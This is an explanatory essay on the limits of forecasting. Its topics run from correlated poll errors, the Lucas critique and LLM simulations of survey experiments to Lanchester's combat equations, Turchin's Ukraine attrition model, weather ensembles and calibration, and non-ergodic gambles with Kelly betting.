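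Different songs became hits in different worlds. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th among people who chose independently, but first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well, but a song in the top five for independent listeners had only about a 50% chance of reaching the top five in a given world. Downloads were more unequal when people could see the counts, especially when the website listed the most popular songs first. A forecaster could therefore predict that a few songs would dominate, but could not reliably predict which ones.

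A simple model shows why a larger audience need not make the outcome more predictable. An urn starts with one red and one black ball, and each ball drawn at random is returned with another of the same colour. As the draws continue, the share of red balls approaches a limit that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Any two draws have a correlation of 1/3, because early draws affect all the later ones. By the formula for correlated averages, the standard deviation of the share of red draws never falls below about 0.29. The share can be forecast well after the first few hundred draws, but not from the contents of the starting urn.

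### Errors that polls share

Much weaker correlations can make an opinion poll less accurate. In a random sample of 1,000 people, a candidate's share has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Houshmand Shirani-Mehr and colleagues compared 4,221 late polls with the results of 608 US elections and reported in 2018 that the typical error was about 3.5 points. Polls of the same election tended to miss in the same direction, by an average of about 2 points.

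These numbers are consistent with a shared error and an independent error that each have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, since √(2.5² + 2.5²) is about 3.5. Averaging 20 such polls reduces the typical error only to 2.6 points, and averaging a thousand reduces it only to 2.5. The shared error can arise when one candidate's supporters are less willing to answer, or when pollsters make the same wrong assumption about who will vote.

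A correlation of 0.0025 between individual respondents is enough to produce this 2.5-point limit. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of respondents would be no more informative than a perfect random sample of 400 people. In 2020, US national polls overstated Joe Biden's lead over Donald Trump by an average of 3.9 points, and interviewing more people in the same way would not have fixed this error.

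### When people react to the forecast

Publishing a poll can also change the result. Suppose a candidate would win 56% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but each point above 50% in a published forecast makes supporters more complacent and lowers the candidate's share by 0.2 points. A forecast of 56% then produces a result of 54.8%. A forecast of 55% produces exactly 55%, so it is correct even though people react to it.

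In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that there is a public forecast that stays correct after people react to it whenever the result changes continuously with the forecast and stays within fixed limits. Finding that forecast requires knowing how people will react, and there may be more than one. If depositors believe a prediction that their bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and cause it to fail, but a prediction that the bank is safe could also have come true.

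Sometimes no public forecast can be correct. The economist Brian Arthur described a bar that 100 people enjoy visiting only if fewer than 60 of them go. If everyone believes a forecast of 40 visitors, all 100 will go, and if everyone believes a forecast of 80, nobody will. Someone who keeps their forecast secret may still be able to predict attendance.

### When policy changes the pattern

People can also change their behavior in response to a policy based on a past regularity. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships in past data may therefore be a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, an objection now called the Lucas critique. The standard example is the Phillips curve, the observation that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. This suggested that governments could reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation.

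A simple version of the problem adds the inflation that people expect, πᵉ:

u = u* − a(π − πᵉ)

Here u is unemployment, π is actual inflation, u* is the unemployment rate when inflation matches expectations, and a measures how strongly unemployment responds to unexpected inflation. Suppose u* is 5%, a is 0.5 and expected inflation is 2%. Based on past data, one would expect raising inflation to 6% to reduce unemployment to 3%. This works until employers and workers expect 6% inflation and set prices and wages accordingly. Unemployment then returns to 5%, while inflation stays at 6%.

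Inflation and unemployment therefore do not form a closed macrostate, because their future also depends on expectations. Leaving expectations out did little harm while they were stable. US unemployment rose from 3.5% in 1969 to 8.5% in 1975, and inflation rose from about 5.5% to about 9%. A sharp rise in oil prices contributed to these increases, so they were not a clean test of Lucas's argument. Lucas wanted economists to model people's goals and constraints, which a policy is less likely to change, but such a model can be wrong about those too.

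Birth rates can also change abruptly with policy. Romania banned most abortions in 1966, and births rose from about 274,000 that year to 528,000 in 1967. People then found other ways to avoid having children, and the birth rate fell from 3.7 children per woman in 1967 to about 2 in 1983. Neither the years before the ban nor the first year after it would have been a good guide to its long-term effect.

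### Simulating experiments with language models

Researchers can measure some reactions in advance with an experiment, and language models are becoming useful for predicting the average results. Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, to simulate the participants in 70 US survey experiments that had measured 469 effects, such as how much a message changed people's opinions. *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments* (2026) reports that the predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, including in studies published after the model's training data ended, and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85.

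A model can achieve a high correlation by ranking the effects well, even if it gets their sizes wrong. According to the economist Steve Bickley, GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. The correlations were lower in a second set of 15 very large studies, but still comparable to those of expert forecasters.

Individual answers are harder to predict than averages. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chiron, a model trained on questionnaires, personal writing and published experimental results. Its average accuracy in predicting a particular person's answers and choices was 0.50, compared with 0.39 to 0.42 for leading general-purpose models. In 15 experiments it had not seen, it correctly predicted the direction of 38 of 42 average effects. These scores measure different things and are not directly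 comparable, but the gap fits the pattern found in surveys of real people.

Chiron also predicted the size of effects much more accurately than the general-purpose models. Ye and colleagues measured each effect by dividing the difference between two groups' average answers by the standard deviation of the answers within a group. The average error was 0.22 for Chiron and between 1.25 and 3.9 for the general-purpose models. The people simulated by the general-purpose models gave answers that were too similar, which made the standard deviation too small and greatly inflated the effects. Even an error of 0.22 matters, because many real effects in social science are no larger than that.

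Simulated opinion polls have related problems. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) found that simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look almost universal. Generating more respondents with the same model does not correct these errors, because all the simulated people share them.

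## Lanchester's equations and the prediction of battles

The result of a battle depends on the actions of thousands of people, but military planners have long tried to predict it from a few totals. The best-known method comes from Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer who began publishing on the subject in 1914. According to the Dupuy Institute (2017), an American organization that compiles data on past battles, a Russian officer named Mikhail Osipov published a similar theory in 1915, apparently without knowing of Lanchester's. Both theories treat the sizes of the two armies as a closed macrostate, meaning that the current sizes determine the later ones.

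### The square law and the linear law

Let A and B be the numbers of soldiers on the two sides. Suppose every soldier can see the enemy, aims at one target and moves on to another when that target falls. Each side then loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it:

A′ = −bB

B′ = −aA

Here A′ and B′ are the rates at which the two numbers change. The coefficient a is the number of enemies that one soldier on side A puts out of action per unit of time, and b is the same for side B. Dividing the first equation by the second gives dA/dB = bB/(aA), or aA dA = bB dB. Integrating both sides shows that

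aA² − bB² = constant

If this constant is positive, side B runs out of soldiers first and side A wins. An army's strength is therefore its effectiveness times the square of its size, a result known as the square law. If both sides are equally effective, an army of 1,000 that fights an army of 800 to the end has √(1,000² − 800²) = 600 survivors.

The linear law describes unaimed fire, such as shells that land somewhere in an area the enemy occupies. More soldiers in the area means more hits per shell, so losses depend on both numbers:

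A′ = −bAB

B′ = −aAB

Now dA/dB = b/a, so aA − bB stays constant, and 1,000 soldiers who fight 800 equally effective ones have only 200 survivors.

The laws differ because concentrating a force gives it an advantage when fire is aimed. Under the square law, 1,000 soldiers who fight two equally good groups of 500, one after the other, defeat the first with 866 left and the second with 707 left. Under the linear law, splitting the enemy would make no difference, and both sides would be wiped out. Osipov tested his theory on past battles. *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) recounts that he proposed a power of 3/2 instead of 2 for the larger ones, which would leave about 430 survivors in the fight against 800.

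### Lopsided and even fights

Under the square law, 1,000 soldiers beat 990 equally effective ones and have 141 survivors. But if the smaller force is 2.1% more effective, it wins with 26 survivors. A force of 800 would need to be over 56% more effective to beat 1,000.

| Effectiveness of the smaller force, relative to the larger | 1,000 against 800 | 1,000 against 990 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Larger wins, 699 left | Larger wins, 465 left |
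| 1 | Larger wins, 600 left | Larger wins, 141 left |
| 1.021 | Larger wins, 589 left | Smaller wins, 26 left |
| 1.25 | Larger wins, 447 left | Smaller wins, 424 left |

Nobody can measure an army's effectiveness to within 2% before a battle. The square law can therefore help predict who will win a lopsided fight, but it is of little use when the sides are evenly matched.

The equations also leave out luck. In a version where chance decides which side suffers each casualty, 1,000 soldiers beat 990 equally effective ones only about 65% of the time. This luck averages out in larger armies, so 100,000 soldiers almost always beat 99,000. But an error in the estimate of b applies to every soldier on side B, so it matters as much in a large army as in a small one. Similarly, polling more people doesn't remove a bias that all the respondents share.

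### Fits to past battles

In 1954 J. H. Engel tested the square law on American records from Iwo Jima, the Pacific island that US forces invaded in February 1945. *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law* (Stymfal, 2022) repeated the calculation. It starts with 54,000 American and 21,500 Japanese troops, adds 6,000 Americans on the third day and 13,000 on the sixth, and runs for 36 days. Engel's equations, with one coefficient for each side, reproduced the number of American troops in action with an R² of 0.994. The coefficients imply that each Japanese soldier caused about five times as many casualties per day as each American, which is plausible for defenders in bunkers and tunnels.

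This is weaker evidence for the square law than it seems. Engel had daily casualty figures only for the Americans, so the Japanese numbers came from the equations. Stymfal also got an R² above 0.90 with the linear law and with the logarithmic law, under which each side's losses depend only on its own numbers. A smoothly changing total is easy to fit. When Stymfal calculated Japanese effectiveness separately for each day, it varied widely and tended to fall, although it should be constant under the square law.

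Better tests became possible when researchers compiled daily figures for both sides in two other battles of the Second World War. The first was the German offensive in the Ardennes in the winter of 1944–45. Bracken (1995), in *Lanchester models of the ardennes campaign*, combined soldiers, tanks, armored personnel carriers and artillery into one measure of strength, and used a general equation that includes all three laws:

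A′ = −b BᵖA^q

The square law has p = 1 and q = 0, the linear law has p = q = 1, and the logarithmic law has p = 0 and q = 1. Bracken concluded that the linear law fits, but used only ten days of the battle. Fricker (1998), in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, used the whole campaign, added air sorties, and found that neither the linear nor the square law fits. Pincombe and colleagues count Fricker's result as support for the logarithmic law.

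The second battle was Kursk, where German and Soviet armies fought in July 1943. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) found that none of the three laws fit either battle well or did consistently better than the others. One reason is that many units in a campaign are not fighting on a given day. *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk* (Dinges, 2001) reports a considerably better fit when only the units that were fighting are counted, and Lucas and Dinges later published results for these units. The R² values for Kursk and the Ardennes in the table are from Pincombe and colleagues.

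| Data | Square | Linear | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iwo Jima, American troops in action | 0.994 | 0.903 | 0.941 |
| Ardennes, weighted strength | about 0.3 | about 0.3 | about 0.3 |
| Kursk, Lucas and Turkes | about 0.1 | about 0.1 | about 0.1 |
| Kursk, only units that were fighting | 0.289 | 0.622 | 0.535 |

The Iwo Jima row is not comparable with the others, because it measures how well the equations reproduce a running total instead of each day's losses.

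Lucas and Dinges also divided Kursk into four phases according to what the Germans were doing, such as attacking prepared defenses or withdrawing. With separate coefficients for each phase, all three laws reached an R² of about 0.8. But a model that used only the average losses in each phase, ignoring the size of both armies, also reached about 0.8, so the number of soldiers added almost nothing to the fit once the phase was known.

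Pincombe and colleagues found a possible reason in the ammunition records. The weight of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired each day, multiplied by the number of Soviet soldiers, had a correlation of 0.89 with Soviet losses. The linear law would predict this if ammunition replaced the number of shooters. But from the fourth day on, the amount fired was unrelated to the number of German soldiers, so the number of soldiers, which Lanchester's equations use as a stand-in for shots, was a poor measure of the firing at Kursk.

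### From fitting losses to predicting winners

All these studies estimated the coefficients from the battle they were trying to explain. A planner has to choose them before the battle and also guess which units will fight and when. A good fit to the losses therefore does not show that anyone could have predicted the winner.

Fain (1977), in *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare*, examined both winners and losses in 60 engagements in Italy in 1943 and 1944, most of which lasted two or three days. The ratio of the two forces was a poor predictor of success. Fain also repeated an earlier analysis of battles from 1618 to 1905, which had estimated an exponent that should be 0 under the square law and 1 under the linear law. Fain's estimate was about −0.6, close to the earlier result. Taken literally, this would mean that troops become more deadly as they suffer casualties. The fit improved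 somewhat when Fain separated the engagements by how well the defenders had prepared their position.

Christopher Lawrence, the director of the Dupuy Institute, argues against the equations in the institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed*. He lists nine studies, beginning with Fain's, and says that none established the square law and none really established the linear law either. This is a little too strong, since Bracken and Dinges both reported that the linear law fit best. But their results depended on which days and units they counted, and a law of combat should not change when an analyst adds three more weeks of the same campaign. The evidence against the square law as a general description of land battles is strong.

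The equations can still be useful for comparing options. An army whose weapons are half as effective as the enemy's needs 41% more soldiers than the enemy to compensate under the square law, but twice as many under the linear law. A planner who does not know which law applies still learns that the answer depends heavily on whether troops can see and concentrate on their targets. In a 1951 textbook that Lawrence quotes, Philip Morse and George Kimball similarly thought such equations could show what would happen if conditions stayed the same, but expected them to apply only to very simplified forms of warfare. The US Naval Postgraduate School still teaches models of this general kind, and *Aggregated Combat Models* (Caldwell, Hartman and colleagues, 2022) contains its course notes.

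### Concentration and the 3:1 rule

Even if the square law held exactly in each part of a battlefield, the total sizes of the armies might not be enough to predict the result. Suppose two equally effective armies of 1,000 fight in two separate sectors. The defender puts 500 soldiers in each, and the attacker puts 800 in one and 200 in the other. The attacker wins the first sector with 624 soldiers left and loses the second, where 458 defenders survive. If the survivors then fight each other, the attacker wins with 424 left.

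But the fight in the second sector ends sooner. If the 458 defenders could join the first sector immediately, the two sides there would again be exactly equal, with about 655 soldiers each. The starting totals are the same in both cases, and the result depends on how quickly the defenders can move.

Davis (1995), in *Aggregation, Disaggregation, and the 3:1 Rule in Ground Combat*, worked out when a square law for sectors leads to a closed law for a whole theater. If both sides spread their troops evenly and conditions are the same everywhere, the totals also follow a square law, with coefficients that depend on the share of troops each side keeps in reserve. If the attacker concentrates, the coefficients depend on strategy, command and how long it takes to move reserves. A more detailed simulation of the fighting would not supply these coefficients, because they depend on decisions made above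 the level it represents.

According to an old rule, an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to break even. In the square law, the sides break even when they lose the same fraction of their troops per day. For this to happen at a ratio of 3:1, each defender must be nine times as effective as each attacker. Davis shows that the same rule can't hold at every scale. An attacker can assemble three times the defender's strength in a few sectors while using small forces to pin down defenders elsewhere. If the rule is true for one sector, the break-even ratio for a theater with several sectors is typically closer to 1.5:1. In mobile combat, where neither side has prepared positions, it may be 0.8:1 or 0.9:1.

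The evidence for any fixed ratio is poor. Lawrence (2009), in *Comparing Force Ratios to Casualty Exchange Ratios*, describes three versions of the rule, each relating the ratio of forces to the ratio of casualties. In the earliest, from a 1958 US Army manual, a force with five times the enemy's combat power would suffer about a fifth of the enemy's losses. The Dupuy Institute data supported none of the three. Only one of 628 data points was close to the break-even point in a version from the RAND Corporation, a US research organization.

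Numbers may still affect the odds even if there is no threshold at 3:1. *Finding the Important Factors in Battle Outcomes*, a thesis from the Naval Postgraduate School, groups battles by campaign and finds that the force ratio is a valid estimator of the outcome. Past battles are also a biased sample, because commanders who attack when outnumbered usually have some other reason to expect success.

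### Surprise, skill and the decision to stop

Some of those other reasons could in principle go into the coefficients. A river or a minefield makes attackers less effective, and a surprise attack makes defenders less effective until they recover. But a planner has to know about such factors in advance to include them, and the defenders' planner would not know about a surprise attack.

The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Military Power* (2004) that the way an army uses its forces, which he calls force employment, often matters more than their number or their weapons. Troops who spread out, use cover and combine infantry, armor and artillery can survive fire that would destroy the same troops in the open. In 1940 Germany defeated France in six weeks, largely by sending its tanks through a weakly defended part of the front. The Allies had more tanks, so a model based on tank numbers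 would have favored them.

The equations also assume that the armies fight until one side has nobody left, whereas most armies retreat or surrender long before that. Suppose 1,000 soldiers fight 800 equally effective ones under the square law, and the larger force will give up after losing 10% of its troops and the smaller after losing 20%. When the larger force is down to 900 and gives up, the smaller still has 671 and has lost only 16%, so the smaller force wins.

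Losses often do not explain the decision to stop fighting, either. The Dupuy Institute's *Battle Outcomes* (2017) describes a 1987 study in which Robert McQuie examined 80 engagements fought between 1941 and 1982. Casualties, real or perceived, were only occasionally a factor when commanders broke off an unsuccessful battle. Other reasons included enemy maneuvers, such as getting around a unit's flank. Morale also matters, since a unit that panics may collapse after light losses.

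### A forecast for Ukraine

Wars of attrition, in which each side tries to exhaust the other, might be easier to predict than single battles. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began in February 2022 and had become such a war by the end of that year. In November 2023, before the outcome was known, Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, registered a test of two opposing hypotheses in *Empirically Testing Predictions of an Attrition Warfare Model* (Turchin, 2023). The first, from the economist Paul Krugman, is that economic power tends to decide such wars. The United States and the European Union had a combined economic output about 20 times Russia's, so this hypothesis predicts that Ukraine will win. The second, from the former US intelligence officer Scott Ritter, is that Ukraine was losing soldiers and equipment faster than it could replace them, so Russia will win.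 Turchin also allowed for a third possibility, that unforeseen events would decide the war.

Turchin's model has four equations for each side. With i for one side and j for its enemy, and with production and stocks both counted in shells, they are:

- Production: dPᵢ/dt = rᵢ(1 − Pᵢ/Sᵢ)
- Stocks: dQᵢ/dt = Pᵢ − gᵢQᵢ
- Enemy casualties: dCⱼ/dt = kᵢgᵢQᵢ
- Enemy army size: dNⱼ/dt = hⱼ(1 − (Nⱼ + Cⱼ)/Mⱼ) − kᵢgᵢQᵢ

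Production P initially grows at a rate set by r and levels off at S, which depends on the size of the economy. Each side fires a fixed fraction g of its stock of shells, Q, per day, and each shell causes k casualties. The enemy recruits at a rate h that falls as it uses up its pool of potential soldiers, M. Unlike in Lanchester's equations, casualties depend on the ammunition fired rather than on the number of soldiers, which fits the evidence from Kursk.

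For a preliminary run, Turchin assumed that Ukraine fired 5,000 shells a day and Russia 20,000, and that each side caused one casualty for every 30 shells. That makes about 670 Ukrainian and 170 Russian casualties a day. To decide when a country would give up, he looked at nine cases from seven earlier wars of attrition. Battle deaths ranged from 0.6% to 4.4% of the population, with a median of 2.65%. This gave a threshold of 500,000 to a million for Ukraine and 3 to 4 million for Russia.

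With these numbers, Ukraine reached its threshold long before Russia. Russia reached its threshold first in a run where its shell production fell by 80% and Western production grew twice as fast as in the first run. Turchin also ran the model ten times with random changes to the parameters, and all ten runs had the same outcome. But the model drew new random changes at every time step, so they largely cancelled out. If Russian shells had actually caused half as many casualties as Turchin assumed, that error would have affected every step of every run. The agreement among the ten runs is therefore only weak evidence that the forecast is right.

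Turchin has continued to favor the second hypothesis. In August 2025, he wrote in *War in Ukraine VII* that the Ukrainian army could now collapse at any moment, and that under the model it would be surprising if Ukraine were still fighting after February 2027. In *Is Ukraine-Russia War Entering the End Game?*, from May 2026, he still considered Ukraine's defeat inevitable unless something extraordinary happened, but would not predict when. Warwick Powell made a more specific prediction in *Estimating Trajectories in Attritional Warfare*, using a modified Lanchester model that counts a soldier as one unit of force, an armored vehicle as ten and a shell as 0.01. According to Turchin, this model predicted that Ukraine's decline would begin to accelerate between July and September 2026.

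### Drones and the opposing assessments

Other analysts thought the war was moving in Ukraine's favor. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) reported in May that Russian forces had advanced an average of 2.9 square kilometers a day in the first four months of the year, down from 9.8 in the same months of 2025. Russian casualties had reportedly exceeded recruitment since December 2025. In July, RAND's *Ukraine's Winning Strategy Against Russia* (2026) argued that Ukraine was winning a war of attrition, which many had expected to favor Russia because its population is about three times as large. Many of the casualty figures behind both assessments come from Ukrainian or Western officials, and the Institute openly calls for more support for Ukraine. Its territorial estimates are easier to check, because analysts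 can compare them with video and satellite images.

Drones explain much of this. The Institute describes a zone extending 15 to 25 kilometers from the front in which drones threaten any soldier or vehicle. Neither side can mass troops there, so both lose much of the advantage of concentration. Russian attackers have often advanced in groups of one to three. Ukraine also uses drones to hit supply trucks more than 100 kilometers behind the front.

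Turchin accepts that the model wrongly assumed artillery would cause most casualties, but argues that only the casualty rate matters, whatever the weapon. That is true in the equations, but the preliminary run calculated casualty rates from the number of shells each side fired, so Russia's fourfold advantage in shells produced its fourfold advantage in casualties. If drones now cause most casualties, the shell count no longer justifies that ratio. Turchin also notes that drones may let a smaller army hold its positions, which would make Powell's threshold for army size too high.

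By November 2026 the front had moved little in six months. *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war* (Cole, 2026) reports that Russia had a net loss of territory in both September and October, and that Ukraine put Russian losses in October at more than 54,000 troops. Estimates for November disagree about which side gained ground. *Putin's Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026) cites an Institute estimate that Russia gained just under 20 square kilometers, while *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій* (Костенко, 2026) reports that Ukraine regained 88 square kilometers. Either figure is less than 0.02% of Ukraine's area.

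The war in Ukraine has not ended. *Map shows how Ukraine war shifted* (Cole, 2026) reports that talks in Abu Dhabi in November produced an agreement to exchange prisoners but no progress on Russia's demand that Ukraine withdraw from the Donbas region. *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* (Fenbert, 2026) reports that Ukraine and its allies were preparing in early December for further talks with Russia.

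### What can already be scored

| Prediction or assumption | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Artillery causes most casualties (Turchin, 2023) | Wrong |
| Ukraine's decline accelerates between July and September 2026 (Powell) | No sign of it at the front, where Russia lost ground in September and October |
| Ukraine is no longer fighting after February 2027 (Turchin, 2025) | Not yet due |
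| Ukraine reaches its limit of battle deaths long before Russia (Turchin's preliminary run, 2023) | Unknown until reliable counts exist |
| One side wins the war | Undecided |

Powell has since said that the turning point might come in January or somewhat later, which makes the forecast harder to refute. The monthly casualty figures in the news don't show how many soldiers died in battle, because they usually combine the dead and the wounded.

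The 2023 plan measures the outcome by the share of Ukraine's pre-2014 territory that Russia holds when the war ends. A complete Ukrainian victory would be 0%. A Russian victory would mean holding the five regions it has annexed and more, perhaps Odesa and Kharkiv. Turchin wrote in 2025 that the economic hypothesis would be rejected no matter when the war ended, but by these rules it is too early to reject either one. Russia held about 18% in November 2023, and at the pace the Institute reports for 2025, it gained less than one percentage point that year. A ceasefire near the present front would therefore be close to what Turchin defined as a stalemate, which neither hypothesis predicts.

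## Ensemble forecasts and the actor who plays once

Nobody can rerun the war in Ukraine, so its outcome will not show whether a forecast that gave one side a 70% chance of winning was good. Weather forecasters can check their probabilities because they issue thousands of them a day and soon find out what happened.

They get these probabilities from an ensemble, which here is a set of forecasts for the same period. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble has 50 altered runs and one unaltered run, each 15 days long. ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026) explains how the altered runs are made:

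1. ECMWF estimates the present weather 50 times, each time adding random errors of a realistic size to the observations.
2. It also adds disturbances that would grow quickly. The starting state consists of about a billion numbers, so 50 random samples could easily miss the errors that matter most. ECMWF therefore calculates which patterns would grow most over two days and adds a random mixture of them to each run.
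3. During each run, it randomly varies 27 uncertain quantities in the parameterizations of clouds, convection and other processes. In November 2024 this replaced the older method of multiplying the parameterizations' output by random numbers.

Forecasters then count the runs. If 35 of the 50 have rain in Paris on Friday, the forecast probability of rain is 70%. Even a perfect ensemble of this size would typically have a sampling error of about 6.5 percentage points when the true probability is 70%.

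An altered run is, on average, less accurate than the unaltered one, according to ECMWF's *Medium Range Ensemble*. But the differences among 50 runs indicate how uncertain the forecast is, which a single run can't do. Past the weather horizon, the weather in the runs differs about as much as the weather on randomly chosen days from the same season.

### Calibration and sharpness

*Verifying probabilistic forecasts* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004) defines a forecasting method as calibrated if events it gives a probability of p happen with frequency p. Sharpness measures how narrow the forecasts are, whether or not they are right. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) sets the goal of making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

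Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a town. One forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain every day. Another gives a 10% chance on half the days and a 50% chance on the other half, and it rains on 10% of the first group and 50% of the second. Both forecasters are calibrated, but the second is sharper and more useful.

A scoring rule combines the two qualities in one number. For rain, a common rule takes the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The first forecaster averages 0.21 and the second 0.17. Exaggerating by saying 90% instead of 50% would worsen the second forecaster's average to 0.25. For quantities such as temperature, forecasters use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the same squared error over every possible threshold.

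### How good current ensembles are

Since July 2025 ECMWF has also run a machine-learning ensemble, AIFS ENS. Its neural network is trained to achieve a low CRPS, and random numbers fed into the network make the runs differ. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that the ensemble's errors are typically 5–15% smaller than the physics-based one's. For rain, the improvement gives half a day to a day of extra warning. AIFS ENS also predicts the positions of tropical cyclones better, but underestimates the storms' strength. Lang and Magnusson found in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that its runs differ too much in several quantities high in the atmosphere. This is probably because ECMWF designed the starting disturbances for the physics-based model, which has larger errors.

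The result was different for wind speed near the ground. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, compared the two ensembles at 9,246 weather stations in the autumn of 2025. The physics-based ensemble's CRPS was about 4% better, perhaps partly because its grid is finer (9 kilometers instead of 30). Both ensembles were badly overconfident and did worse than a forecast that used each station's last 50 observations. After Kocsis and Baran corrected each ensemble using its errors over the previous 60 days, both beat that forecast up to 11 days ahead, and most of the difference between the two ensembles disappeared.

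Calibration depends on the quantity being forecast. In a calibrated ensemble, the spread of the runs should match the typical error of their average. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports that the two matched to within a few percent for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble from the third day on, for five of six quantities averaged over grid cells. An ensemble can be well calibrated for a region but not for a much finer detail, such as the wind at one station in it.

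Fifty runs of one model also share that model's errors. NOAA, the US weather agency, addresses this by combining 31 machine-learning runs with 31 physics-based ones. NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* states that the mixture consistently outperforms either group alone, although NOAA (2025) found that the mixture's hurricane intensity forecasts were worse than those from the physics-based runs.

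Machine-learning ensembles are still improving. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system with a CRPS 6.5% better on average than that of its predecessor, GenCast, which had already beaten ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Google launched a newer system in September 2026, and *WeatherNext 3* reports the best medium-range skill so far. ECMWF upgraded both of its ensembles in May 2026, so the comparisons by Haiden, Lang, Kocsis and their coauthors describe earlier versions.

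At longer range, forecasts can be skillful without being precise. Snell (2026) reports in *AIFS-SUBS* that an experimental ECMWF machine-learning ensemble matches the physics-based one from the second week to the sixth. Its November 29 forecast for Christmas week 2026 showed temperatures about 1 °C above normal across most of Europe. At that range, this means only that mild weather is somewhat more likely than usual.

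### What a probability means for a single attempt

Suppose a company's survival depends on a product launch, and a calibrated forecaster gives the launch a 70% chance of success. Neither success nor failure would prove the forecast wrong. It takes about 40 similar cases to tell a forecaster whose 70% predictions come true 70% of the time from one whose 70% predictions come true only 55% of the time.

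On the frequency view, the 70% is the success rate of a class of similar launches, and someone has to choose the class. Launches by this company and launches during a recession may have different success rates. The number is still useful as part of a policy. Someone who makes 100 unrelated decisions, each with a 70% chance of success, will succeed in about 70 of them, give or take 5, even if no decision comes up twice. But this average is of little use if one decision matters more than all the others combined, or if failure would prevent further decisions.

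On the degree-of-belief view, a probability measures a person's confidence, so it can apply to a single event. Someone who is 70% confident of success should be willing to pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the launch succeeds. If they were also 40% confident of failure, they would pay up to $1.10 for one ticket on success and one on failure, which together always pay $1. Consistent beliefs avoid this sure loss but can still be inaccurate. The forecaster's good record in similar cases is a reason to adopt the 70%.

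On either view, the probability can help the company decide, but it does not make the outcome any less risky.

### The average player and the typical player

Even an actor who plays many times can be misled by an average. The physicist Ole Peters often uses a gamble in which a fair coin decides whether a player's wealth rises by 50% or falls by 40%. Each toss multiplies wealth by 1.05 on average, so after 100 tosses the average is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131 times the stake. But a typical player gets 50 heads and 50 tails and ends with

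1.5⁵⁰ × 0.6⁵⁰ = 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005

or about 0.5% of the stake.

| Tosses | Average wealth (stake = 1) | Typical (median) wealth | Chance of ending ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 25% |
| 10 | 1.63 | 0.59 | 38% |
| 100 | 131 | 0.005 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10⁻²³ | 0.01% |

A few very lucky players account for the high average. After 100 tosses, more than half of the average comes from players who got at least 71 heads, about one player in 60,000.

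Wealth in this gamble is not ergodic, because the average over many players grows by 5% per toss while almost every player's wealth shrinks by about 5% per toss in the long run. The average change in the logarithm of wealth does predict a single player's long-run growth, because logarithms turn repeated multiplication into addition.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) uses the gamble to argue that past data may not support predictions, but warns that real complex systems are less regular than this example. The warning is important because anyone can calculate the exact probability of every result of the gamble, which shows that a lack of ergodicity does not by itself make a system unpredictable.

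### Kelly, Samuelson and Peters

In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, proposed a rule for how much of one's wealth to bet: choose the fraction f that maximizes the average growth of the logarithm of wealth. For this gamble, the growth per toss is

g(f) = ½ ln(1 + 0.5f) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4f)

which is highest when f is 1/4.

| Share of wealth bet on each toss | Average after 100 tosses | Typical result | Chance of ending ahead |
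|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (Kelly's rule) | 3.5 | 1.86 | 69% |
| 50% | 11.8 | 1 | 46% |
| 100% | 131 | 0.005 | 14% |

The economist Paul Samuelson objected to treating this rule as right for everyone. In expected-utility theory, a person assigns a utility to each outcome and chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Kelly's rule is correct for someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth, but people differ in how much risk they want to take. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (2011), a reprint of a 1979 article, Samuelson grants that a Kelly bettor who plays for long enough will almost certainly end up ahead of someone who follows another rule. But some people may care more about the rare cases in which the Kelly bettor ends up behind. For example, someone whose utility is −1 divided by wealth should bet only about 12% of their wealth on each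 toss, however many tosses there are. Someone who values every dollar equally should bet everything each time, even though they will almost certainly lose nearly all of it.

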